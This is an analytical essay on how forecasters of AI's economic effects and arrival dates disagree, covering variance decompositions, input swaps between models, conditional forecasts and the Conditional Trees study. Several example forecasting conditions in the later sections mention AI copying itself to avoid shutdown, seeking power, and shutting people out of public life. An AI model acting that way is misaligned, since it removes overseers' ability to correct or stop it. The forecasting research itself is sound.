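| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 28.7 × 0.165 | 4.74 | 78.4% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 28.7 × 0.0225 | 0.65 | 10.7% |

The two invented forecasters' disagreement accounts for about 14% of the variance, and three quarters of that comes from disagreement about which scenario will occur. They disagree mainly about AI capability.

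### What the economists disagreed about

The real answers look quite different.

| Forecast | Own uncertainty within scenarios | Disagreement within scenarios | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, growth to 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Economists, growth to 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Economists, labor force participation in 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
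| AI experts, labor force participation in 2050 | 34.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

More than four fifths of the variance in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Nearly all of the disagreement between them is about how the economy will perform at a given level of AI. That disagreement has a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points of growth, and disagreement about which scenario will occur adds less than 0.1.

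The second figure is tiny, even though the economists' probabilities varied a good deal, because $\Delta$ is small. The published shares imply that the economists on average expected growth to be only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than otherwise. At that value, doubling the probability of rapid progress from 10% to 20% raises an economist's growth forecast by only about a tenth of a point. The formula squares $\Delta$, so the second figure would rise quickly if the economists expected rapid progress to add more to growth. If they expected it to add about 7 points, with the same probabilities and the same disagreement within scenarios, the two kinds of disagreement would be equally large.

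Disagreement about capabilities therefore matters little here, because the economists share a belief about mechanisms, namely that even very capable AI will change growth only modestly within a few years. In their written reasons, they most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, and they also mentioned shortages of energy and chips. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, reports that the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to emphasize AI-driven scientific breakthroughs. The arguments about adoption, bottlenecks and AI research thus appear within the scenarios, where respondents assume the same AI but disagree about its effects.

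Other evidence in the study supports the main result. Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-average chance forecast only slightly higher growth than the rest, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped a lot. In February 2026, a related expert panel gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities than the survey's respondents had, but made similar economic forecasts.

Forecasters disagree more about labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62.6% in January 2025, and the median economist expected 58.3% in 2050, or 55.0% in the rapid scenario. Within scenarios, the economists' disagreement about 2050 has a standard deviation of about 4 points, three times that for 2030. They differed over whether new jobs will replace lost ones and how governments will respond. Among AI experts, disagreement within scenarios is larger than individual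 forecasters' own uncertainty.

The figures for 2050 are weaker evidence about economic mechanisms than those for 2030, because the scenarios specify what AI can do at the end of 2030 but not over the following twenty years. Two economists might agree that the moderate scenario will come true, but disagree about whether AI will overtake people at most jobs in 2035 or never. The decomposition counts this as disagreement within a scenario, although it is about what AI will be able to do.

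### Doubts about the split

The researchers worry most that the scenarios are vague. Each one combines research, coding, creative work and robotics, which may advance at different rates. Two people who assume "rapid" progress may therefore picture different AI systems, and the calculation then counts their disagreement about AI as a disagreement about economics. The written answers reassured the researchers somewhat, because most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress in cognitive work than in robotics.

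Merging the slow and moderate scenarios has a similar effect, because it hides part of the economists' disagreement about the chance of slow progress, which was their widest disagreement about capability. The resulting error is probably small. The median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart, so even large differences in their probabilities would shift about 1% of the total variance from one kind of disagreement to the other.

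A more serious problem is that economists disagree about growth for reasons unrelated to AI. Respondents mentioned trade wars, immigration and an aging population, and different views on any of these add to the disagreement within scenarios. The 16.1% is therefore the most that disagreement about AI's economic effects could contribute, apart from any the survey missed.

Some answers were also inconsistent. Suppose a respondent gives the rapid scenario a 30% chance and expects growth of 5% in it, give or take 1.5 points, but sees only a 10% chance that growth will exceed 3.8% overall. The rapid scenario alone implies a chance of about 24%. No distribution for the other scenarios can make these answers consistent, and the formula returns a negative variance for those scenarios. The researchers excluded between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, for this reason.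 Such inconsistencies are most likely when someone gives rapid progress a high probability and a large effect, so the exclusions may have removed some of the people whose forecasts depend most on capability.

The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues think this may have pulled forecasts too close to those rates. If so, it would have lowered $\Delta$, which would have made capability appear less important.

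### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite view in 2025. Karger and colleagues quote him: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought forecasters differed mainly about how fast AI would improve, and less about how quickly it would spread or how well it could replace human services.

The published forecasts fit his reading. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) lists fourteen of them. In twelve, AI adds less than 3 percentage points to annual growth. The other two allow for full automation. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of about 18% a year if AI can do everything within 20 years, and Epoch AI's GATE model gives about 30%. As Cunningham has complained, most of the academic forecasts effectively assume that AI will not improve, so they could hardly produce growth rates this high.

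The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different sets of forecasts. Among economists who expect the rapid scenario to add about one percentage point to growth, disagreement about its probability barely changes the growth forecast. For someone who expects it to add 15 points, raising the probability from 10% to 20% adds a point and a half to the forecast. Few people in the survey expected an effect that large, and even the AI experts' median for growth in the rapid scenario was 5.3% a year by 2050.

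A published model's output may also differ from what its builders believe. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE's paper, said he did not personally predict average growth of 30% in the United States over the next ten years. He expected such growth later, partly because he doubted the model. The gap between published numbers can therefore be much wider than the gap between people's own forecasts.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* explains the spread with three questions. The first is what kinds of work AI can do, which depends partly on AI's capabilities and partly on what a job consists of.

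### From economic effects to arrival dates

Karger and colleagues divide forecasts of the economy by the level of AI that people assume, but they don't measure how much views about self-improvement and bottlenecks each affect forecasts of arrival dates. A 60% chance for the slow scenario could come from an economist who doubts that AI can speed up its own development, or from one who expects a shortage of chips.

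The same arithmetic would work for dates. A survey could ask each forecaster how likely AI research is to speed itself up strongly, and when the milestone would arrive if it did and if it didn't. $R$ would then stand for the mechanism instead of the level of AI. Years would be an awkward unit because a few very late dates can dominate a variance. Eli Lifland, for example, once gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would come after 2085. If a forecaster thinks the event may never happen, the variance isn't defined. Using the probability of arrival by a fixed year avoids both problems, but the result would depend on the year chosen.

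### Exchanging inputs

When two forecasters have written down their models, an analyst can swap parts between the models instead of surveying the forecasters. In the feedback equation from earlier, each bit of progress speeds up the next. An event at distance $X$ arrives after $5\ln(1 + X/5)$ years with feedback and after $X$ years at a constant pace.

An early forecaster expects feedback and a distance of 10, which gives 5.5 years. A late forecaster expects a constant pace and a distance of 20, which gives 20 years. Their forecasts are 14.5 years apart, and they disagree about both the mechanism and the distance.

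| | Distance 10 | Distance 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace with feedback | 5.5 years | 8.0 years |
| Constant pace | 10.0 years | 20.0 years |

The early forecast is at the top left of the table and the late one is at the bottom right. The mechanism's share of the gap between them depends on which factor you change first. If you change the mechanism first, the date moves from 5.5 years to 10, so the mechanism accounts for 4.5 years, or 31% of the gap, and the distance accounts for the rest. If you change the distance first, the date moves only to 8 years, and changing the mechanism then adds the last 12, or 82% of the gap.

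Both calculations are correct. Feedback saves more time over a longer distance because it has longer to build up, so its effect depends on the distance. Changing the mechanism alone adds 4.5 years, and changing the distance alone adds about 2.5. The remaining 7.5 years, half of the gap, appear only when both change, so assigning them to either disagreement is arbitrary.

A common compromise is to average over all the orders, which here gives the mechanism 57%. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. Its shares always add up to the whole gap, but it splits the shared part equally. Publishing only the 57% would hide the range from 31% to 82%, so an analyst should publish the range as well.

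The mechanism's share also depends on whether you measure the gap as a difference or a ratio. The late forecaster's wait is 3.6 times as long as the early one's. Using the logarithm of that ratio, the mechanism's share is 46% when it changes first and 70% when it changes last. These two shares are closer together than the ones for the difference, but their average, 58%, is almost the same.

Some shares fall below 0% or above 100%. Forecasters A and B from the survey's example expect growth of 4.4% and 2.76% overall. If B adopts A's probabilities first, B's forecast rises to 3.84%, and probabilities explain 66% of the gap. If B adopts A's growth rates first, the forecast falls to 2.6%, because A expects less growth than B in the scenarios that B thinks most likely. Switching to A's probabilities then has to close a gap larger than the original, so their share is 110%. The two shares for probabilities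 average 88%, which broadly agrees with the variance calculation, where disagreement about the scenario accounted for 77% of the total. The two methods measure slightly different things, so their percentages needn't match.

An analyst can change three inputs in six different orders, and ten inputs in more than 3.6 million. A computer can sample the orders, but the analyst still has to decide what counts as one input. Any explanation of why a forecast changed has the same problem, including the AI Futures Project's explanation of why, in December 2025, its new model gave later dates.

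### One growth formula, several sets of inputs

Economists have already done something like this exchange with a formula from Daron Acemoglu. In Cunningham's summary, Acemoglu assumed that AI can affect 20% of tasks in the American economy and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all tasks. If automating each task saves an average of 27% of its labor costs, productivity rises by about 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07% a year.

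Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same formula with parameters based on their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's estimate. The mechanism is the same, so the whole difference comes from the parameters. A team at the International Monetary Fund kept Acemoglu's inputs almost unchanged for Europe and expected a gain of about 1% over five years. That period is half as long as Acemoglu's, which alone doubles the yearly figure.

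If a formula only multiplies its inputs, doubling the share of tasks doubles the result whatever the savings are. So if you measure gaps as ratios, each input contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which you change the inputs. The order matters in models with feedback, and most arguments about early dates for AI depend on feedback.

The formula also allows a rough test of Cunningham's claim. Suppose AI could affect every task and firms automated all of them within the decade, instead of 4.6%. Acemoglu's arithmetic would then give about 15% more productivity, or 1.4% a year. This is twenty times his estimate of 0.07% but far below the 18% growth in Korinek and Suh's scenario. The true figure would be higher, because better AI would presumably also save more than 27% per task and the formula is meant for small changes. Still, most of the gap remains after a very large change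 in the assumption about capability. It comes from a different mechanism, in which plentiful machines replace scarce labor and the number of workers no longer limits output.

The other route starts with Korinek and Suh's model, in which growth takes off only after automation passes a threshold. If AI never got beyond 4.6% of tasks, the economy would presumably stay below that threshold and grow at an ordinary pace. On this route, capability accounts for almost the whole gap. Explosive growth needs both very capable AI and an economy in which machines can fully replace people, so Cunningham and his critics can each make their preferred cause look decisive by changing it last.

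### Superforecasters' inputs in Epoch's model

In 2023 Epoch AI released the Direct Approach, an interactive model that estimates when developers will have enough computing power to train transformative AI. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar ran the model with forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risk. The tournament's 80 superforecasters and 89 experts had predicted several quantities similar to those the model takes as inputs.

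| | Epoch's defaults | Tournament experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.6–4.5 times | 1.4–1.7 times | 1.2–1.6 times |
| Model's median date | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 65% | 53% |
| Respondents' own probability by 2070 | not asked | 16% | 3.75% |

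Changing the parameters can move a forecast date a long way even when the mechanism stays fixed. The model's median is 29 years later with the superforecasters' parameters than with Epoch's defaults. Spending growth made the largest difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The forecasts predate ChatGPT, so their dates are outdated. The ranges in the first two rows are also only roughly comparable.

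The bottom row is more surprising. With the superforecasters' own inputs, the model's estimate was a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organizers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. The model's estimate with Epoch's defaults is 72 percentage points higher than that direct answer. Replacing the defaults with the superforecasters' inputs closes 23 of those points, about a third, and leaves 49 unexplained.

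Several things could explain the remainder. Hadshar had no tournament forecasts for some of the inputs and left those at Epoch's values. The event definition probably matters too. The direct question was about an economic impact, a rise in world output to at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, whereas the model estimates when enough computing power will be available. A superforecaster could accept the model's date for the computing power and expect the economy to absorb AI slowly. Or the superforecasters may not have believed that computing power determines the date.

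This calculation changes the parameters first and then the model. The reverse order would require putting Epoch's numbers into the superforecasters' own model of AI progress, but the tournament collected forecasts and reasons, not equations. The calculation also starts from Epoch's defaults, which extrapolate past trends and which its staff did not offer as their overall forecast.

### The AI Futures Model and its authors

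Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead share the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI research speeding itself up, and differ only in the parameters they use. When the first version came out, Kokotajlo told a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog that he and Lifland preferred different settings for various parameters. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) gave some of these settings. The three agree about how large the range of human ability is, all using a multiplier of 4 or slightly more for how far the best human researchers' taste exceeds the typical researcher's. They disagree about how quickly AI moves through that range. For the speed at which AI's research taste improves, Lifland used 2.3, Halstead 2.69 and Kokotajlo 3.

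But the authors adjust the model's output by hand, which brings back mechanisms that the shared equations leave out. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. The model had produced late 2030 with Lifland's parameters, and he moved that to early 2032. If Kokotajlo's date was close to his model run, as it was the following August, then roughly half of the gap between them came from outside the model.

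Halstead made more elaborate adjustments in August. He cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly because of unknown errors. For the next stage, he capped how long progress could take in most of the simulations, because the model ignores AI's ability to speed up chip design and production. In a quarter of the simulations, he also set a minimum of six months, in case some steps have to happen one after another. An analyst who exchanged only the three authors' parameters would miss the feedback loop that the cap adds and the bottleneck that the minimum adds.

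The classification matters a lot for one parameter in the original version, which sets whether the time horizon grows superexponentially. A forum commenter replying to titotal reported that setting it to plain exponential growth moved the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder to 2042. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that people strongly disagree about this trend.

In the code, that disagreement is about a number, but it is also about whether each further step will soon be easier for AI than the last, which most people would call a disagreement about how progress works. An analyst who classifies it as a disagreement about parameters will conclude that two users of the model share a mechanism and that none of the gap between their dates comes from mechanisms. Classifying it as a disagreement about mechanisms could attribute most of the same gap to mechanisms, even though neither person's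 forecast has changed.

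## Conditional forecasts and the search for decisive questions

Swapping inputs between two models works only if both forecasters have written their models down. People without equations can do something similar by naming an event that would matter to them and forecasting twice, once assuming it happens and once assuming it doesn't. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues did this when they predicted growth under each AI scenario. Two people can also use such *conditional forecasts* to find which future observation would do most to settle their dispute.

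### Splitting a forecast in two

Let $U$ be the event that people want to forecast and $C$ the condition. The overall forecast has to be the average of the two conditional ones, weighted by how likely the condition is:

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\neg C)\,P(U \mid \neg C)$$

Suppose A and B accept the same definition of advanced AI but disagree about whether it will arrive before 2032. They condition their forecasts on whether AI research is measurably faster by the end of 2027.

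| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the condition holds | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Chance of arrival if it holds | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Chance of arrival if it fails | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| Overall chance of arrival | 56% | 16% | 40 points |

A's total is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, and B's is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05.

The gap between A and B is 40 points today, but at the start of 2028 it will be 20 points if research has sped up and 15 if it hasn't. It can shrink in both cases only because they disagree about how likely the speed-up is. If they agreed on that, today's gap would be a weighted average of the two later gaps and would lie between 15 and 20 points. If B adopted A's 60% for the speed-up, B's total would rise to 38%, closing 22 of the 40 points. If A adopted B's 20%, A's total would fall to 32%, closing 24. So 55% to 60% of the dispute is about whether research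 will speed up, and the rest is about how likely AI is to arrive in either case.

They nearly agree about how much the condition matters. It makes a difference of 60 points to A's forecast and 55 to B's.

Each also expects the other's forecast to move toward their own. A thinks the condition will probably hold, and so expects B's forecast in 2028 to average 38%, up from 16%. B expects A's to average 32%, down from 56%. Neither expects their own forecast to change on average, because each person's conditional forecasts average out to their present one.

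### Two measures of a useful question

The Forecasting Research Institute uses two measures to rank conditions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the formulas and reports on an adversarial collaboration about AI's dangers.

*Value of information* is how much one forecaster expects to learn about $U$ from finding out whether $C$ happened. It relies on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a new probability $p$ with an old one $q$:

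$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \log_{10}\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The divergence is zero when the two are equal and grows as they separate. If $p$ is right, it equals the average gain in log score from forecasting $p$ instead of $q$. (A log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened.) Value of information averages the divergence over the two outcomes:

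$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U \mid C)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg C)\,D\big(P(U \mid \neg C)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

For A this is 0.6 × 0.0554 + 0.4 × 0.1183, or 0.081. For B it is 0.2 × 0.2155 + 0.8 × 0.0255, or 0.064.

These numbers are hard to interpret on their own, so the institute divides each by its maximum, which is what the forecaster would gain by learning whether $U$ is true. That maximum is the entropy of the forecast, $-q\log_{10}q-(1-q)\log_{10}(1-q)$ with $q = P(U)$, and equals 0.298 for A and 0.191 for B. Learning whether the condition holds would therefore remove, on average, 27% of A's uncertainty and 33% of B's.

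Real questions score far below the maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and would move to 28% if AI proved able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, or to 15.7% if it didn't. With a 35% chance of the first outcome, the question scores about 2% of the maximum, which was high for their study.

*Value of discrimination* is how much two forecasters expect a question to narrow their disagreement. It measures disagreement by adding the divergences in both directions:

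$$J(p, q) = D(p \,\|\, q) + D(q \,\|\, p)$$

With subscripts for the two forecasters, the formula is

$$\text{VOD} = J\big(P_A(U), P_B(U)\big) - w\,J\big(P_A(U \mid C), P_B(U \mid C)\big) - (1-w)\,J\big(P_A(U \mid \neg C), P_B(U \mid \neg C)\big)$$

The weight $w$ is a compromise between A's and B's probabilities for the condition. The compromise odds are the square root of the product of their odds. A's odds are 1.5 and B's are 0.25, so the compromise odds are 0.61, which is a probability of 38%.

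| | A | B | Disagreement $J$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 56% | 16% | 0.330 | |
| If the condition holds | 80% | 60% | 0.085 | 38% |
| If it fails | 20% | 5% | 0.102 | 62% |

The expected disagreement after 2027 is 0.095, so the value of discrimination is 0.235, or 71% of the present disagreement. In percentage points, the same weights give an expected gap of about 17 points, a reduction of only 58%. The logarithms give extra weight to changes near zero. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted this because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. This emphasis suits extinction risks better than the chance of AI by 2032, so anyone who applies the measure to dates should also report the gap in points.

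A question can be worth asking even if its value of discrimination is negative, meaning that the answer would move two people's forecasts further apart. Evidence about feedback would do this to the steady forecaster and the feedback forecaster.

### The Conditional Trees study

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested whether interviews with experts would produce better conditions for forecasts than forecasting sites already had. Its final question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Because that question is about extinction, the study is evidence about a method for finding conditions, and its rankings of them don't carry over to forecasts of when AI will arrive.

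The researchers individually interviewed 21 AI and existential-risk experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They found the experts through their funder and their own contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%. They offered $1,000 for any interview that led to one of the most valuable questions.

Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and would raise that probability the most. The interviewee picked the best one, or a combination, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming that it had happened. This made the first branch of a *conditional tree*, a diagram in which each event changes the odds of the events after it. By default, the interviewer and interviewee added two more branches, for 2050 and 2070. Those years turned out to be a poor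 fit for people who expected AI soon, so the interviewers began letting interviewees choose their own.

The interviewers later regretted not asking how likely each event was, since the value of information depends on that probability. They also noticed that people tended to propose dramatic, improbable events.

A team of question writers turned the ideas into 75 questions with definite tests. One expert had suggested a question about the arrival of "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", a term from the researcher Joe Carlsmith. The question became whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident that such a system existed. The test is clear, but it depends on Carlsmith's opinion rather than directly on whether the system exists.

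Eight superforecasters then gave snap judgments on all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers used these judgments, along with guesses from colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a shorter list. Superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes rating each of 13 interview questions. Eleven experts rated most of the same questions, with four to six of them answering each one. The superforecasters' average forecast of the probability of extinction was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%.

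The table gives the average share of the maximum value of information for some of these questions and for one from a forecasting site.

| Condition | Due | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems keep many people from voting, moving freely, or using their money or the internet | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
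| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Spending on computing is high, and safety is hard and politically neglected | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI is both generally capable and aligned with human intentions | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
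| Machines reach parity with human intelligence (from a forecasting site) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The superforecasters mostly preferred questions about visible harm, while the experts preferred questions about whether developers can make AI safe. These preferences are weak evidence at best because so few people took part. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions in either group.

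The last row is the most relevant to dates. The superforecasters gave machine parity by 2040 a 53% chance, but they thought that learning whether this happens would hardly change their forecasts of extinction. The same question is more useful for forecasting when AI will arrive, because the answer would settle most of the matter.

The same point weakens the study's main comparison. McCaslin and colleagues chose ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and asked the superforecasters to rate them the same way. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but the evidence for a difference was weaker (p = 0.10).

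The interviewees had been trying to find signs of extinction, while users of the sites had picked questions they found interesting. A question about AI-made movies had 1,023 traders on Manifold and a score of 0.00%, but it might do much better as a clue to how fast AI is improving. The sites also focused more on AI capabilities and investment, which made up 48% of the topic labels the researchers gave to site questions and 36% of those for interview questions. The interview questions' ninefold advantage may therefore shrink or reverse when the final question is a date, but finding out would require repeating the exercise.

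The study's central assumption, that people will revise their forecasts as they said they would, remains untested because the 13 rated questions fall due between 2030 and 2070. The researchers plan to check it when the first answers come in, in 2030. The closest thing to a test so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. But those were ordinary forecasts from an earlier tournament, and someone who predicts the next three years well may still misjudge how the results will change their mind.

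### Conditions as signs, causes and puzzles

A's forecast of 80% if research speeds up does not mean that the speed-up would bring AI sooner, because A may expect a surge of investment in chips to cause both the speed-up and AI's earlier arrival. A government that slowed research to lower the chance of arrival from 80% to 20% would be misreading the forecast.

Rosenberg and colleagues point out that people can answer a conditional question in two ways. They can imagine that only the condition changes, or they can ask what else would probably be true in a world where it held. For example, new AI regulations might make AI safer, but their passage might also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough to make politicians act. Participants' written reasons suggest that most answered in the second way. The *Conditional Trees* interviewers didn't ask about causes.

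This limits the study of mechanisms, because claims about mechanisms are claims about causes. Tadepalli, for example, suspects that more computing power for experiments explains much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If research gets faster by the end of 2027, he could accept that the condition had held and still doubt that AI is improving itself. To separate the two explanations, the condition would have to include the cause, for example that AI tools have at least doubled research output with the same chips. That would be much harder to measure than whether research got faster.

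A and B's condition is also badly worded. A might think that METR's findings at Anthropic already meet it, while B might point to METR's lower estimate for all developers, or require faster research and not just better models. Their 60% and 20% could then reflect different readings of "measurably faster" rather than a disagreement about the condition itself. A usable version would name the measure, the threshold and who decides.

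Forecasters can read even a carefully worded condition differently. The experts' top question in *Conditional Trees* was whether, by 2070, there would be no AI that was both generally capable and aligned. If there were none, the experts' forecasts of extinction would rise by an average factor of 1.5, while the superforecasters' would fall to 0.8 times their earlier level. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters thought a world without aligned AI would more probably be one without any advanced AI, so the condition was about AI's arrival as well as its safety.

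A "warning shot", a harmful incident that might alert people to worse ones, can raise or lower forecasts of catastrophe. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why experts thought extinction would be more likely after an incident in which AI shut people out of public life, since such an incident might frighten governments into action. The institute answered that only a few experts had forecast each question and that this kind of incident might provoke too little reaction. In the adversarial collaboration, the group most worried about AI gave a median forecast of catastrophe of 17% if one version of an escalating series of disasters occurred and 37% if another version did. For both versions, the median was about 23% if the disasters did not occur.

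### Rare conditions and small numbers

The score for AI shutting people out of public life shows how fragile judgments about unlikely events can be. One superforecaster gave that event a 0.5% chance but, if it happened, would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. For that person, the question scored 25% of the maximum. The average over all eight was 3.55%, so the other seven averaged about 0.5%.

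If the same person had given the event a 0.25% chance and kept the other two numbers, the score would have been 12% instead of 25%. Hardly anyone can tell by intuition whether an unprecedented event has a one in 200 or a one in 400 chance, yet the formula's ranking depends on that guess.

Rare conditions are also hard to learn from, because only one of the two conditional forecasts can be scored. If research doesn't speed up by the end of 2027, there will be no way to check whether A's 80% was reasonable. When a condition has a 5% chance, the more interesting forecast, which assumes the condition is met, goes unscored 19 times out of 20. Questions about AI dates can partly avoid this problem by using conditions that have close to even odds and will be resolved within a year or two, though the events that would most change a forecaster's mind are often improbable.

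Another problem with adding conditions is that good questions may overlap. If two conditions would give a forecaster the same information, each scores well alone, but the second adds almost nothing to the first. To address this, McCaslin and colleagues asked seven of the superforecasters to consider every combination of four top questions, which makes 16 scenarios (ten questions would make 1,024). The group's estimate of extinction risk would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did.

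The group's average estimate before any of these events was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey months earlier. Two people had raised their forecasts about fourfold, and the rest hadn't changed theirs. The two may have been reacting to AI news since the main survey, or to the exercise itself. If working through scenarios can change a forecast that much, the earlier forecasts were less stable than their precision suggests.

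### Forecasters who think in different terms

*Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Hickman, 2025) treats such changes as a benefit. Molly Hickman, who worked on both of the institute's studies, thinks that experts often don't know what they believe until they break it into parts. In her example, someone forecasts 10%, then considers a related event and gives answers that imply 13%. Hickman's version of the formula leaves the inconsistency in because the person has learned something from it.

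The score then mixes the effect of the condition with the inconsistency between the person's forecasts. If the person first says 10%, then says 13% whether or not the condition holds, the condition makes no difference, yet the formula gives it 1.4% of the maximum, about as much as the fifth-best question in *Conditional Trees* got from the superforecasters. That study avoided the problem by asking for three of the four numbers and calculating the last. The Forecasting Research Institute's code, *voivod*, includes a version of the formula for each case, so two studies that report "value of information" may not have calculated the same thing.

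Hickman's main argument is about who chooses the conditions. She thinks people who disagree often use different "primitives", the basic concepts from which they build their picture of the world. One person may think in terms of how competent institutions are in general, and so treat questions about two different crises as nearly the same question. Another may judge each crisis separately and need both questions. Researchers who give both people the same tree record different numbers on the same branches and miss the difference in structure.

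AI forecasters differ in this way. The AI Futures Project thinks in terms of research speed, coding ability and research taste, so A and B's condition fits its model well. Narayanan and Kapoor think in terms of invention, products, adoption and adaptation. Faster research might barely change their forecast of when AI will have economic effects. The condition would then have almost no value of information for them, and its low score would not show what evidence would change their forecast. That evidence could be a change in how firms organize work, or in who is liable when AI makes a mistake.

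Hickman proposes that each person build a tree and then put their own numbers on the other's. They can then check whether they disagree about how likely a condition is, how much it matters, or which conditions go together. A skeptic might also find a condition on the other tree that they had never considered and add it to their own. This wouldn't work for someone who finds the other person's terms meaningless, but their refusal to give numbers would at least show where the dispute lies.

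The method takes a lot of time, and AI might do some of the work. At the 2023 Manifest forecasting conference, Hickman and Rajashree Agrawal had half the people in a room write questions that would help predict something hard to forecast, such as the share of marriages in 2050 that will be same-sex. The other half rated those questions alongside ones from a version of GPT-3.5, without knowing which were which. On average, they rated the model's questions as more informative. The contest was very small, as Hickman says, and the model is now several generations old.

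### Conditional questions in public

Forecasting sites can put such questions to thousands of people. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) includes the study's question about extinction, four of its most informative conditions, and, for each condition, a pair of questions on the chance of extinction if it holds and if it doesn't. Manifold, where people trade on the answers, has versions of the same questions. Prediction markets usually cancel the trades on a conditional question if the condition fails, so the price reflects only the case where it holds.

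Prediction markets are very poorly suited to questions about extinction, because a trader who correctly bets on it won't be alive to collect and one who bets against it has to wait until 2100. They work better for questions about dates. A market on whether AI will arrive before 2032, given faster research by the end of 2027, would either cancel its trades within about a year or pay out by 2032. Its price wouldn't show whether faster research would make AI arrive sooner. The price would also average over traders with different models, so 50% could mean that they all think the odds are even or that two camps are nearly certain of opposite outcomes.

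The sites also use the arrival of AGI as a condition. When McCaslin and colleagues looked in July 2024, two of the top five questions on Metaculus were set five years after AGI. One was whether an AI company would be a military power, and the other was how many digital people there would be, if any. Such questions separate AI's impact from the date it becomes capable, because someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 can both answer them. They still depend on how AGI is defined. If Greg Brockman was right that OpenAI had reached AGI by September 2026, the five years end in 2031, but in Shane Legg's view they haven't started.

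## Whether asking for mechanisms first improves accuracy

A conditional question makes a forecaster think about one event before giving a final number. Researchers can also ask for the whole mechanism first, so that the forecaster explains what drives AI progress, and how fast, before naming a year. Experiments since the 1970s suggest that explaining the mechanism first makes estimates of some quantities much more accurate and estimates of others less accurate, and that it can raise or lower a probability depending on which causes people list.

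### Ways of putting the mechanism first

The simplest design changes only the order, so that the forecaster writes down reasons before giving a number. Researchers can ask for reasons supporting the forecaster's answer, reasons against it, or both.

In *decomposition*, the forecaster estimates the parts of a quantity and calculates the total. In a *causal diagram*, each factor is a box, and an arrow means that one factor affects another. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement would draw an arrow from AI's ability to the speed of research and another back. To calculate with such a diagram, analysts often turn it into a Bayesian network, which needs the probability of each event under every combination of its causes. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities. The network can't contain loops, so the analyst has to spread the feedback over time, with ability in 2027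 affecting research in 2028.

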